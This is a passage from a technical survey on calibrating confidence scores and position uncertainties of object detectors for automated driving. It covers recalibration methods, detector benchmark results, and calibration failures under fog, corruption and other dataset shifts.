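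Adding a sensor does not remove the need for a large test set. Two detectors that each miss fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000 will both miss the same pedestrian less than once in a million only if their misses are independent. Testing the combined rate directly still takes 3 million cases.

### Calibrated for whom?

In the example with near and far pedestrians, the score is correct for pedestrians overall but wrong at either distance. Calibration within groups rules this out by requiring, for every group g and every score p,

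P(correct | score = p, group = g) = p

The choice of groups then determines who benefits. A score can be calibrated for children and for night scenes but still be far too low for children at night. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2018) addresses this by requiring approximate calibration on every sufficiently large group in a rich collection of overlapping groups. Very small groups remain unprotected because there is too little data to check them.

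*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration relative to the people or programs that use a network's scores. A network is decision-calibrated for a set of users if the average loss they would compute from its scores equals the average loss they actually incur. Calibrating all class probabilities jointly for every possible user can require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of classes. The paper showed that this number grows only polynomially for users who choose between a limited number of actions.

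For the planner in the previous section, braking incurs a loss B whether or not the danger was real, and continuing incurs a loss C if there is a collision. Only the cases in which the planner continues therefore matter, and in those cases the average computed risk has to equal the share that end in a collision. If the planner continues 100,000 times with an average computed risk of 0.0002, it should have 20 collisions. If it has 100, the computed risk is badly wrong for this planner, although its average differs from the collision rate by only 0.0008.

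This condition is also easier to check than full calibration, since nobody can observe whether a vehicle that braked would otherwise have hit someone. But it applies only to one planner with one cost ratio. An existence filter also needs high scores to be accurate, even though their accuracy doesn't affect this planner once it brakes. If the filter and planner share a score, a team has to test it for both.

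Decision calibration is still an average, so understated risk for children at night can be offset by overstated risk for adults in daylight. Checking decision calibration within each group would reveal this, but only if each group has enough cases where the vehicle kept going.

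## Experiments with recalibration after training

Recalibration corrects a miscalibrated network's scores without changing the network itself. Engineers run the network on labelled data that it did not train on, compare its scores with the outcomes, and fit a function from score to probability. This takes little computing time and works even on a purchased detector that a team can't retrain. On new data of the same kind, it often removes most of the average calibration error. The benefit to a filter or planner depends on which function the engineers fit and which event's probability it estimates.

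Recalibration must be fitted on held-out data, because a network's scores are usually more accurate on the images it was trained on. *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* warns against treating a detector as well calibrated if its correction was fitted on training data.

### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant T before the softmax:

score of class k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

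A temperature T above 1 makes the scores less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme. Engineers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data.

Suppose ten held-out image crops all have logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for "other". Seven show pedestrians, two show cyclists and one shows something else.

| T | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Other | Average log loss |
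| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | 1.066 |
| 2 | 0.736 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 0.806 |
| 2.2 | 0.705 | 0.180 | 0.114 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.613 | 0.225 | 0.162 | 0.823 |

The best T is about 2.2. Guo and colleagues prove that at the best T, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit that the scores predict. Here the true classes have an average logit of (7·4 + 2·1 + 1·0) / 10 = 3.0, and at T = 2.2 the scores predict 0.705·4 + 0.180·1 = 3.0. The scores still don't match the frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 exactly, because a single constant can't set three numbers independently.

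Temperature scaling preserves the order of the classes within each image, so it doesn't change accuracy. With three or more classes, it can still change how images rank by their top score. For example, an image with logits of 3, 0 and 0 has a top score of 0.909, and one with logits of 2.2, 0 and −10 has a top score of 0.900. At T = 2, these scores become 0.691 and 0.749, so the second image ranks higher. In a detector with softmax scores, this could change which of two overlapping boxes non-maximum suppression keeps.

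### Platt scaling and beta calibration

For a yes-or-no score with logit z, Platt scaling fits two numbers, again by log loss:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·z + b)))

The factor a has the same effect as 1/T in temperature scaling. The shift b moves all log-odds by the same amount, which is the correction needed when the share of pedestrians changes. For the classifier trained on 50% pedestrians and used where they make up 5%, a = 1 and b = −2.94 turn a score of 0.9 into the correct 0.32. Temperature scaling cannot make this correction because, with two classes, it always leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged.

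After recalibration, a Bayesian filter still has to divide out a prior. The recalibrated score is a posterior for the mix of cases in the held-out data, so π in the filter's update becomes the share of pedestrians in those data rather than in the training set.

Beta calibration starts from the score s instead of the logit and fits three numbers:

log-odds = c + a·ln(s) − b·ln(1 − s)

Beta calibration is the same as Platt scaling when a and b are equal. When they differ, it can correct scores more strongly near 0 than near 1, or the reverse, so it suits detectors whose low scores are about right but whose high scores are inflated. Platt scaling keeps the order of the scores if a is positive, and beta calibration keeps it if both a and b are positive.

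Several methods extend these ideas to many classes. Vector scaling gives each class its own factor and shift. Matrix scaling also lets each class's logit affect every other class. Dirichlet calibration, the multi-class form of beta calibration, applies the same kind of matrix to the logarithms of the scores. These methods can correct a network that systematically mistakes cyclists for pedestrians, but they can also change the top class. For K classes, matrix scaling and Dirichlet calibration each fit K² + K parameters, which is 12 for three classes and 10,100 for a hundred.

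### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

Histogram binning sorts the held-out scores into bins and replaces every score in a bin with the share of correct cases there. If 65% of detections scored between 0.8 and 0.9 are correct, each of them gets 0.65. The method can correct a reliability curve of any shape, but it erases all differences between scores in the same bin. It can also reverse the order of two bins if the higher one has, by chance, a smaller share of correct held-out cases.

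Isotonic regression also produces a step function, but it finds the steps from the data, and the probability never falls as the score rises. For example, if five detections have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and only the second, fourth and fifth are correct, the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The outcome falls from 1 to 0 between the second and third detections, so the procedure averages those two, and the fitted probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

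Recalibrated probabilities of exactly 0 or 1 are dangerous in a Bayesian filter. A probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, so no later reading can lower it. Histogram binning also outputs 1 when every case in a bin is correct. One simple protection is to add one correct and one wrong case to each bin, which turns 50 out of 50 into 51/52, or about 0.98.

Recalibration methods that use bins need more data than those that fit a formula. An observed rate of 90% from 100 cases has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so 15 bins with 100 cases each need at least 1,500 detections, and more if the scores are spread unevenly. Platt scaling can work with far fewer because it uses every case to fit the same two parameters. However, it can also output a probability of 0.001 when no held-out case is near that value. This probability is extrapolated from the formula, so a team whose planner has a risk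 limit of 0.001 would still need thousands of cases to check it.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Effect on ranking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling | 1 | Keeps the order of classes in each image |
| Platt scaling | 2 | Keeps the order of scores if a > 0 |
| Beta calibration | 3 | Keeps the order of scores if a, b > 0 |
| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | Creates ties, can reverse scores |
| Isotonic regression | 1 per step | Creates ties, never reverses scores |
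| Vector scaling | 2K | Can change the top class |
| Matrix scaling, Dirichlet calibration | K² + K | Can change the top class |

The entries for Platt scaling, beta calibration, binning and isotonic regression apply to a single yes-or-no score. With several classes, a team usually fits one function per class and rescales the results to sum to one. This can change which class scores highest.

### Results for image classifiers

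Guo and colleagues compared most of these methods in 2017. The table shows the ECE on test images for four of their networks:

| Network and images | Before | Temperature | Binning | Isotonic | Matrix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet 110, CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.050 | 0.255 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 | 0.065 | 0.024 | 0.132 |
| ResNet 50, bird species | 0.092 | 0.019 | 0.043 | 0.052 | 0.211 |
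| DenseNet 161, ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.052 | did not converge |

On CIFAR-100, matrix scaling fitted 10,100 parameters on 5,000 held-out images and made calibration worse. Vector scaling learned nearly the same factor for every class, so it had almost the same effect as a single temperature. Guo and colleagues concluded that these networks were miscalibrated mostly because their logits were all too large by a similar factor.

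Histogram binning also reduced accuracy, raising the DenseNet's classification error on ImageNet from 22.6% to 48.3%. Isotonic regression raised it only to 23.2%. The 25,000 held-out images average 25 per class, too few to fill the bins of 1,000 separate functions.

Even temperature scaling left some large gaps between confidence and accuracy. For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ECE from 0.104 to 0.012, but the largest gap in any bin fell only from 0.215 to 0.194. Guo and colleagues caution that this maximum is very sensitive to the choice of bins, so the remaining gap may come from a bin with few images.

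### Corrections that use the box

A detector provides more than a score. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, a 2020 paper by Küppers with three colleagues, adds the box's position, width and height as inputs to the correction. The simplest version is Platt scaling with more terms:

log-odds = w₁·z + w₂·x + w₃·y + w₄·width + w₅·height + c

Two boxes with the same score can then get different probabilities. More flexible versions also model how the inputs vary together.

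Küppers and colleagues tested three detectors on everyday photographs from COCO. They fitted each correction on 70% of the validation images, tested it on the rest, and averaged over 20 random splits. These are the errors with boxes grouped by score, width and height, using beta calibration:

| Detector | No correction | Score only | Score, width and height |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SSD | 0.114 | 0.107 | 0.047 |
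| Faster R-CNN | 0.183 | 0.053 | 0.041 |
| R-FCN | 0.105 | 0.045 | 0.034 |

For SSD, the score-only correction barely helped, although it reduced the ordinary error, which groups boxes by score alone, to 0.013. A team that checked only a reliability diagram would have thought the problem was solved. SSD's scores were apparently too high for some box sizes and too low for others. For the other two detectors, most of the error was common to all sizes, so correcting the score alone removed most of it.

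Adding the box's position instead of its size made hardly any difference with beta calibration. The remaining errors of 0.03 to 0.05 may be partly noise, because the measure includes bins with as few as eight boxes.

Ordinary expected calibration error (ECE) can be lower for the worse of two corrections. In an artificial example in the paper, a score-only function had an ECE of 0.011 and a position-dependent one had 0.022, although the second was clearly better across the image. With all five inputs, a histogram with three bins per input has 243 cells, and it generally did worse than logistic or beta calibration, which have between 6 and 61 parameters to fit.

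The effect of a correction also depends on where in the pipeline a team fits it. Huseljic and colleagues found that the raw object scores of Faster R-CNN were underconfident and became overconfident after the detector's post-processing. A correction fitted on the raw scores would have raised them and made the final scores more overconfident.

### Recalibration against calibration during training

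Several groups have added a penalty for miscalibrated scores to the detector's training loss. Munir (2023), in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, reported that such a loss surpassed strong calibration baselines on six datasets. Kuzucu and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons with such losses had put recalibration at a disadvantage. Those studies had fitted temperature scaling on a different dataset from the one used to train and test the detector.

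Kuzucu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Deformable DETR on COCO, counting boxes with scores of at least 0.3:

| Method | D-ECE |
| --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.128 |
| Munir's training loss | 0.098 |
| Cal-DETR, the best training-time method | 0.087 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 | 0.142 |
| Isotonic regression fitted on COCO | 0.013 |
| Platt scaling fitted on COCO | 0.009 |

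When only the fitting data changed, isotonic regression went from worse than no correction to far better than any training-time method. This is strong evidence that the earlier ranking resulted from how the comparison was set up.

On Cityscapes street scenes, Platt scaling also did better than temperature scaling. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted one function per class, left low-scoring boxes out of the fitting, and measured the gap between the score and the expected IoU. The error was 0.127 with temperature scaling and 0.096 with Platt scaling. The shift b in Platt scaling probably matters more for detectors than for image classifiers, because a detector's scores also depend on how training weighted background against objects.

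Training-time losses may still be useful despite this comparison. Recalibration had labelled validation images to fit on, and a team can combine the two approaches. *Correctness Metric Matters* argues that calibration during training is worthwhile only if it addresses a problem that rescaling can't fix, such as a badly chosen definition of a correct box.

The results of recalibration also depended heavily on the definition of "correct". Platt scaling fitted to precision reduced D-ECE to 0.009 but raised the localization-aware error from 0.132 to 0.163. Isotonic regression fitted to precision multiplied by overlap reduced the localization-aware error to 0.089 but left D-ECE at 0.102. An existence filter needs scores calibrated to precision, so a team that downloads a "calibrated" detector has to check which definition was used.

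Kuzucu and colleagues also recalibrated 14 detectors of very different designs. The average gap between score and expected IoU ranged from 0.106 to 0.344 before isotonic regression and from 0.067 to 0.089 after it. Accuracy hardly changed. For detectors used on familiar data, a team can therefore choose mainly by accuracy and correct the scores afterwards. The results were weaker on LVIS, a dataset with about 1,000 classes, many of them rare, where the calibration error of a standard detector fell only from 0.252 to 0.171.

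Because recalibration changes the scale of the scores, Kuzucu and colleagues also choose a new operating threshold after fitting.

### Correcting the stated position error

None of the methods so far provides the corrected variance that a Kalman filter needs. Variance scaling multiplies every predicted variance by one constant, as Roberts and colleagues did with their hand-tuned covariances. For Gaussian errors, the constant that minimizes log loss is the average NEES per dimension. If a detector always predicts a variance of 0.04 m² and its squared errors average 0.09 m², the constant is 2.25. The predicted error distribution remains Gaussian, so the filter can use the new variance directly as R. But one constant can't correct variances that are too large by day and too small at night.

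Calibrated regression does not rely on the Gaussian assumption. For each held-out object, engineers calculate where the true position falls in the predicted distribution. If the predictions are well calibrated, 10% of true positions lie below the predicted 10% point, 50% below the 50% point, and so on. Isotonic regression then fits a function from the predicted percentage to the observed one. If 20% of true positions lie below the predicted 10% point, the function maps 0.10 to 0.20.

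With enough data, this recalibration produces intervals that contain the stated percentage of true values on average, whatever the shape of the errors. However, the corrected distribution is generally not Gaussian, so reducing it to a mean and variance for the Kalman filter loses part of the correction. The percentages are also averages over all objects. If every prediction has the same width but errors are small for near objects and large for distant ones, the 95% intervals can contain the true values for 95% of all objects and still miss far more than 5% of the distant ones.

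### A LiDAR detector and its transfer to new data

Feng and colleagues applied both methods to a LiDAR detector that predicts a variance for each of six box coordinates. They trained it on cars from KITTI, a German driving dataset. The detector's class scores were too high below about 0.7 and too low above that. Temperature scaling can't fully correct this pattern because it leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, and that score is too high.

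Feng and colleagues describe most of the position predictions as underconfident at low confidence levels and overconfident at high ones. By their definition, too many true positions lay below the low predicted percentiles and too many above the high ones, so the predicted intervals were too narrow. In their example scenes, the 95% intervals missed real cars until recalibration widened them. Küppers found the opposite in his camera detectors, whose predicted position errors were too large, so a team can't assume the direction of the miscalibration here either.

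The experiments tested three remedies: isotonic regression, scaling (a temperature for the class scores and a separate constant for each variance), and an extra training loss that pushes each predicted variance towards the squared error of that detection. The last column shows the error averaged over the class score and the six box coordinates.

| Method | Class score | Position along the road | Average ECE |
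| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 0.109 | 0.179 | 0.159 |
| Training loss | 0.101 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Scaling | 0.041 | 0.037 | 0.059 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| Training loss and isotonic regression | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.005 |

The training loss helped least with calibration but raised average precision on moderately difficult cars from 78.3% to 81.8%. The original detector had reached 80.8% without predicting variances, so much of that gain only recovered the precision lost by adding them. A single squared error is also a noisy target for a variance, which is an average over many squared errors.

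Isotonic regression and scaling both still worked well with 1% of the recalibration data, equivalent to roughly 19 frames. At 0.4%, isotonic regression became much worse, but scaling did not.

Feng and colleagues then applied the corrections they had fitted on KITTI to nuScenes, a dataset with different places, weather and sensors. The average error fell from 0.218 to 0.126 with scaling and to 0.120 with isotonic regression. They call this good generalization, and a reduction of more than 40% without new labels is useful, but the remaining error was about 11 times what isotonic regression had achieved on KITTI. Refitting isotonic regression on 1% of the nuScenes data brought the error down to 0.030, so about half of the needed correction had transferred from KITTI. This result is for one detector, and the KITTI experiments covered only cars.

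Correcting each coordinate separately also left out the correlations between errors. For cars directly ahead and aligned with the road, the errors in longitudinal position and length had a correlation of 0.62, because the LiDAR measures the near end of a car well and the far end poorly. A Kalman filter given a covariance matrix with zeros off the diagonal treats these errors as uncorrelated, even if each variance is correct.

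### Do extreme scores prove miscalibration?

Melotti and colleagues fitted temperatures of 1.50 for a camera classifier and 1.71 for a LiDAR classifier on KITTI. Most scores stayed close to 0 or 1, and they called the classifiers still overconfident. Their alternative to softmax, described earlier, uses histograms of the logits as likelihoods. A second version also multiplies in a Gaussian fitted to the same logits. Melotti and colleagues later tested both versions on KITTI and on Lyft Level 5, another driving dataset. The table gives mean scores:

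| Cases | Softmax | Histograms | Histograms and Gaussian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI camera, untrained classes | 0.983 | 0.708 | 0.397 |
| KITTI LiDAR, untrained classes | 0.970 | 0.692 | 0.394 |
| Lyft camera, untrained classes | 0.996 | 0.454 | 0.375 |
| Lyft LiDAR, untrained classes | 0.996 | 0.502 | 0.374 |
| KITTI camera, false positives | 0.853 | 0.487 | 0.359 |

The F-score changed by at most about one percentage point. Neither the new layers nor temperature scaling was consistently best on both average and maximum calibration error.

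The published algorithm evaluates the Gaussian, which is meant to be a prior, at the logit of the object being classified, so it counts the same evidence twice. That would normally make scores more extreme, but they come out near one third, probably because the method adds 0.01 to every class before normalizing. If the products for three classes are 0.005, 0 and 0, the top score is 1 without the addition and 0.015 / 0.035, or 0.43, with it. Melotti and colleagues show that larger constants move the scores further from 0 and 1. They chose the constant by trial, checking mainly that classification didn't suffer, so a low score produced this way is not a measured probability.

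Extreme scores alone don't prove miscalibration. If a classifier is right 98% of the time, its top scores must average 0.98 for it to be calibrated. At most one in five of those scores can then be below 0.9, because each score below 0.9 falls short of 1 by more than 0.1 and the average shortfall is only 0.02. A calibrated classifier with this accuracy therefore has a histogram of top scores concentrated near 1. Another network could have the same histogram and be right only 80% of the time, so the scores have to be compared with outcomes to tell the two apart.

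False positives with high scores don't prove that a detector is overconfident. Even if a detector is calibrated, about 50 of every 1,000 detections it scores at 0.95 will be wrong.

The results for untrained classes are better evidence. A network that gives trams and trees an average score of 0.983 as pedestrians, cars or cyclists is wrong every time. The effect depends on how often such objects appear. If they make up 5 of every 100 objects with a score of 0.98, and the other 95 are right 98% of the time, about 93% of the 100 are classified correctly. Temperature scaling couldn't correct this in Melotti's experiments because the validation data contained only the three known classes.

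### What a fitted function cannot correct

Recalibration can't add information that the score lacks. In the 14 detectors that Kuzucu and colleagues corrected with isotonic regression, the average gap within bins of boxes fell below 0.09, but the score of an individual box still differed from its actual IoU by 0.19 to 0.25 on average. Better scores for individual boxes would require new evidence, such as from another sensor or an ensemble of several networks. Recalibration also can't help with a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no score to correct.

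A recalibration function that uses only the score gives the same output for any two detections with the same score. In the earlier example of near and far pedestrians who all score 0.8, the fitted function leaves both groups at 0.8, because that is the rate for the two groups combined. Adding distance as an input would separate the groups, as box size did for SSD, if the held-out data contain enough pedestrians at each distance. A woman and a poster of a woman at the same distance, with the same box and score, would still get the same output.

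Repeated frames cause a similar difficulty. Five calibrated scores of 0.7 fuse to 0.986 whether the frames err independently or all repeat one error. Suppose a team fits a second function to the fused probabilities, and half the tracks at 0.986 have independent errors while the other half have repeated ones. Objects are real 98.6% of the time on the independent tracks and 70% of the time on the repeated ones, so the function maps 0.986 to 0.84. That is correct on average, but it overstates the risk of a false object tenfold on the independent tracks and understates it by about half on the others.

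## Tests on data that differ from the validation set

A recalibration function gives the right probabilities on the road only if each score still goes with the same frequency as in the held-out data:

P_use(correct | score = p) = P_validation(correct | score = p) for every p

This is certain if the validation cases and the cases in use come from the same distribution. Teams can rarely count on that, because they collect validation data before a vehicle enters service, in a limited number of places and seasons. When the two distributions differ, the remedy depends on what has changed.

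### Inputs, class frequencies and labels

Write x for the sensor data and y for the true label. Their joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

In a covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Fog is a typical example. It makes camera images greyer and lowers their contrast, but a careful annotator would still give each image the same label. The network's scores can still be wrong, partly because its training data contained few such images. Also, many different images share the same score, so the fraction of predictions scored 0.8 that are correct can change with the mix of images, even if P(y | x) doesn't.

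In a label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose a team validates its vehicle on main roads and then sends it to the streets around a school. Pedestrians look the same there but are far more common. The prior correction from the section on Bayesian fusion adjusts the scores for this change if the team knows the new frequency of pedestrians.

In a concept shift, P(y | x) changes. For example, one company's annotators might label a person pushing a bicycle as a pedestrian, while another company's annotators label the same person as a cyclist. The correct label for an image then depends on the dataset, and unlabelled images can't reveal the difference, however many there are. The same problem arises when a network that predicts whether people will cross is trained in a city where they wait at the kerb and used in one where they step out.

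Real changes usually combine several of these. On a rainy night there are fewer pedestrians, and they also look different.

### Calibrated on average, overconfident in fog

Suppose a validation set contains 1,000 detections with a recalibrated score of 0.8:

| Scenes | Detections | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 900 | 0.83 |
| Foggy | 100 | 0.53 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.80 |

The score is perfectly calibrated on this mixture, but in fog 47% of these detections are wrong, when the score implies 20%. The fitted function is also right only for this mixture. If half the scenes are foggy, the share of correct detections falls to 0.68, even though the detector performs the same as before in each kind of weather.

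Weather labels can be a poor guide to what a sensor receives, so fitting a separate correction for each kind of weather may be unreliable. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) found that LiDAR detection became more accurate as snowfall got heavier in two winter driving datasets. Falling snow did add noise, but the vehicles in those scenes also returned many more laser points, perhaps because settled snow enlarged them and scattered the light more evenly. They measured accuracy, not calibration, but a correction fitted to "heavy snow" might similarly depend on cars being covered in snow, and fail on a clean car in a blizzard.

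### Detections that pass a gate

A gate is a rule that decides which detections reach the next component. A gate that uses only a calibrated score preserves calibration. For example, if detections scored 0.8 are right 80% of the time, they still are after the tracker drops everything below 0.6. A gate that uses other information can leave the remaining scores miscalibrated.

Suppose a detector gives 10,000 detections a score of 0.9, and 9,000 of them are real objects. Only 200 of the detections are close enough in the vehicle's own lane to trigger emergency braking, and 100 of those are false alarms caused by steam or reflections on a wet road. An engineer looking at the full reliability diagram would find nothing wrong, because 90% of all the detections are real, even though only 50% of those that trigger braking are. Checking the detections that trigger braking separately would reveal the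 problem, though there will be few of them.

A planner that picks the motion with the lowest computed risk tends to pick one whose risk was underestimated. The planner of Serfling and colleagues compares 400 candidates per cycle. Suppose every candidate has a real collision risk of 1%, and the computed risks scatter around it with independent errors of 0.3 percentage points. The lowest of the 400 will then be about 0.1%, so the chosen motion looks ten times safer than it is. In practice the effect should be smaller, because the candidates all depend on the same estimate of the pedestrian's position and so share much of their error.

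Shift adds to the problem because teams also choose the gate on validation data. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* points out that Oksuz et al. and Kuzucu et al. both tuned a threshold for each class on familiar data and kept it for the shifted test data, where it guarantees no particular miss rate. If fog lowers the scores of real pedestrians, a threshold of 0.6 removes more of them, yet the remaining boxes can still be perfectly calibrated.

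### Corrupted images and the 2019 benchmark

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the classic experiment on calibration under shift in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on corrupted copies of the test images, which kept their true labels. They used 16 types of corruption, such as Gaussian blur, each at five intensities.

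The study compared a plain softmax network with several alternatives, including temperature scaling fitted on clean validation images, a deep ensemble and Monte Carlo dropout. The deep ensemble averages the scores of ten networks trained separately from different random starting points. These networks tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. For example, if three networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.30, their average is 0.63, whereas a single network might have reported 0.98. Monte Carlo dropout instead runs one network many times on the same image, switching off different random parts each time, and averages the scores.

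The table shows quartiles of the ECE over the corrupted versions of each test set, so the upper quartile represents the cases with the worst calibration.

| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
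| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling did better than the ensemble at the lower quartile but much worse at the upper quartile. On ImageNet, the ensemble led throughout, and its lead grew from 0.009 to 0.076. Results grouped by corruption intensity showed the same pattern, with the methods performing similarly under mild corruption and ensembles performing best under severe corruption. A single network with twice as many filters did no better than the original, so the ensemble's advantage doesn't come simply from its size. Five networks were enough to get most of the gain.

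Temperature scaling was still better than no correction at every quartile in this table. But Ovadia and colleagues also tested a network that predicted clicks on advertisements, and shifted its data by replacing category values at random. There, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113, and the ensemble, at 0.100, was no better than the plain network. In a test with DNA from known and unknown bacteria, even the best method was right less than 65% of the time when its score was 0.9 or higher.

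### Newer tests on detectors

Later experiments with driving data favour recalibration more, and ensembles less, than the earlier ones did. *Query2Uncertainty* tested a camera detector and a LiDAR detector, both of which output three-dimensional boxes, on nuScenes. The researchers fitted each correction on 40% of the validation data, then measured D-ECE on the rest and on scenes with ten kinds of artificial corruption at three severities.

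| Correction | Camera, familiar | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, familiar | LiDAR, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.086 | 0.130 | 0.155 | 0.225 |
| One temperature | 0.079 | 0.123 | 0.101 | 0.158 |
| Isotonic regression per class | 0.030 | 0.074 | 0.019 | 0.071 |
| Density-aware isotonic regression per class | 0.030 | 0.072 | 0.018 | 0.069 |

With per-class isotonic regression, corruption multiplied the error by 2.5 for the camera and by almost 4 for the LiDAR, but the corrected scores still had less error than the raw ones, by 43% for the camera and 69% for the LiDAR. The paper's text describes ordinary recalibration under corruption as close to no calibration. That description fits the single temperature on the camera detector but not the per-class corrections.

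Corrections to the predicted position errors carried over less well to corrupted data. For the LiDAR detector, scaling the variances per class reduced the average gap between stated and actual coverage of the position intervals from 0.047 to 0.015 on familiar data, but only from 0.064 to 0.053 on corrupted data. A Kalman filter that took R from these variances would therefore lose most of the benefit when the sensor data got worse.

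A change of city harmed calibration less. The researchers trained and calibrated the camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore, where isotonic regression cut the D-ECE from 0.101 to 0.051. The corrections that Feng and colleagues transferred from KITTI to nuScenes also remained partly effective.

Ensembles, which performed best in 2019, did not help these detectors. An ensemble of six camera networks had a D-ECE of 0.091 on familiar data, slightly worse than one uncorrected network, and its average precision was 33.2%, down from 38.3% for the single network. An ensemble of detectors has to match boxes that belong to the same object before averaging them, and in crowded scenes this matching merged neighbouring cones and barriers. The paper does not report the ensemble's calibration on corrupted scenes, so it does not show whether the 2019 ranking would hold there.

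*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* trained five camera detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them, without recalibration, on another driving dataset that included real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The ECE of the transformer DETR rose from an already very high 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night, and that of Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. The ECE of YOLO11m, a one-stage detector, fell from 0.021 in clear weather to 0.014 at night.

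That improvement is no reason to trust YOLO11m at night, because the ECE leaves out missed objects. The model mainly missed more people at night, finding 36% of them compared with 55% in the clear scenes, while the share of its "person" detections that were correct hardly changed (74% and 75%). The paper also states no minimum score for the boxes it counted, so many boxes with scores near zero may have kept the ECE low. The test images came from a different dataset, so some of the changes may be due to the camera, the place or the annotators.

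### High scores far from the training data

Some overconfidence follows from the network's architecture, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data and how to mitigate the problem* (2019). The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

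Now take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor δ. Beyond some value of δ, the input stays in one region for good, and there the logit of class k is

z_k = δ · (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k and a_k are constants for that region. The difference between two logits grows in proportion to δ unless their slopes happen to be equal, which the theorem excludes with a mild condition. The highest softmax score therefore approaches 1 in almost every direction, however little the input resembles anything in the training data.

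Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature T only delays the top score's approach to 1 as inputs move away from the training data. With two classes whose logits differ by 10, the top score is 0.99995. Setting T = 2 lowers it to 0.993, but it returns to 0.99995 when the difference reaches 20. To keep the score away from 1, the temperature would have to grow with the distance from the training data.

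Pixel values have a maximum, so a foggy photograph is not "far away" in the theorem's sense, and the proof doesn't explain every overconfident score on a strange image. But networks also give overconfident scores to images within the normal pixel range. Ovadia and colleagues found that most of their handwritten-digit networks gave high scores to images of letters, and the classifiers of Melotti and colleagues gave high scores to trams and trees. Hein and colleagues proposed training the network to give nearly equal scores to all classes on noise images and on versions of them altered to provoke high scores. This lowers the scores near such noise, but it can't ensure low scores on every unfamiliar object.

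### Corrections that allow for a shift

If only the inputs have changed, a team can refit its correction with importance weights. Each validation case gets the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_validation(x)

In the fog example, suppose half the scenes in use are foggy. Clear cases get a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and foggy ones 0.5 / 0.1 = 5, and the weighted share correct is 0.68, which is the right value for this mix. Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 1,000 weighted cases carry only about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. The method needs no new labels, but P(y | x) must be unchanged and the validation set must contain some fog. For whole images, the two densities are unknown, so a team would typically train another classifier to tell validation images from new ones and derive the weights from its scores, which must also be calibrated. Even with perfect weights,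 0.68 is an average over clear and foggy scenes, so it is still too high for the foggy ones.

For a label shift, a team can estimate the new class frequencies from unlabelled data. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of pedestrian crops and 5% of background crops on validation data. If it flags 10% of the crops in a new district, the share π of pedestrians there follows from

0.90 · π + 0.05 · (1 − π) = 0.10

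which gives 5.9%. The calculation assumes that pedestrians look the same in both places. If it is dark and the classifier flags only 60% of them, it will flag 8.2% of all crops, and the estimate drops to 3.8%. The prior correction would then lower every pedestrian score because the classifier was missing pedestrians.

Tomani and colleagues (2021) proposed another approach, which is to distort the validation images at random before fitting the correction. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) object in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that this works only as far as the distorted images resemble those the network will receive in use. They instead tested corrections on real shifts, such as images from new hospitals, scanners and wildlife camera locations. The study covered 420 networks and eight tasks, none of which involved driving.

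For single networks, the most reliable method was ordinary temperature scaling with photographs of textures added to the images used for fitting. The textures had nothing to do with the task and numbered about a tenth as many as the original images. This method did at least as well as one designed specifically for shift. It probably works because no class is right for a texture, so the fit favours a higher temperature, which lowers the scores. That would also explain why calibration on familiar images often got worse. Lower scores help when a shift makes a network overconfident, as it usually did here, but *Generalization Under Scrutiny* notes that detectors can also become underconfident in a new domain.

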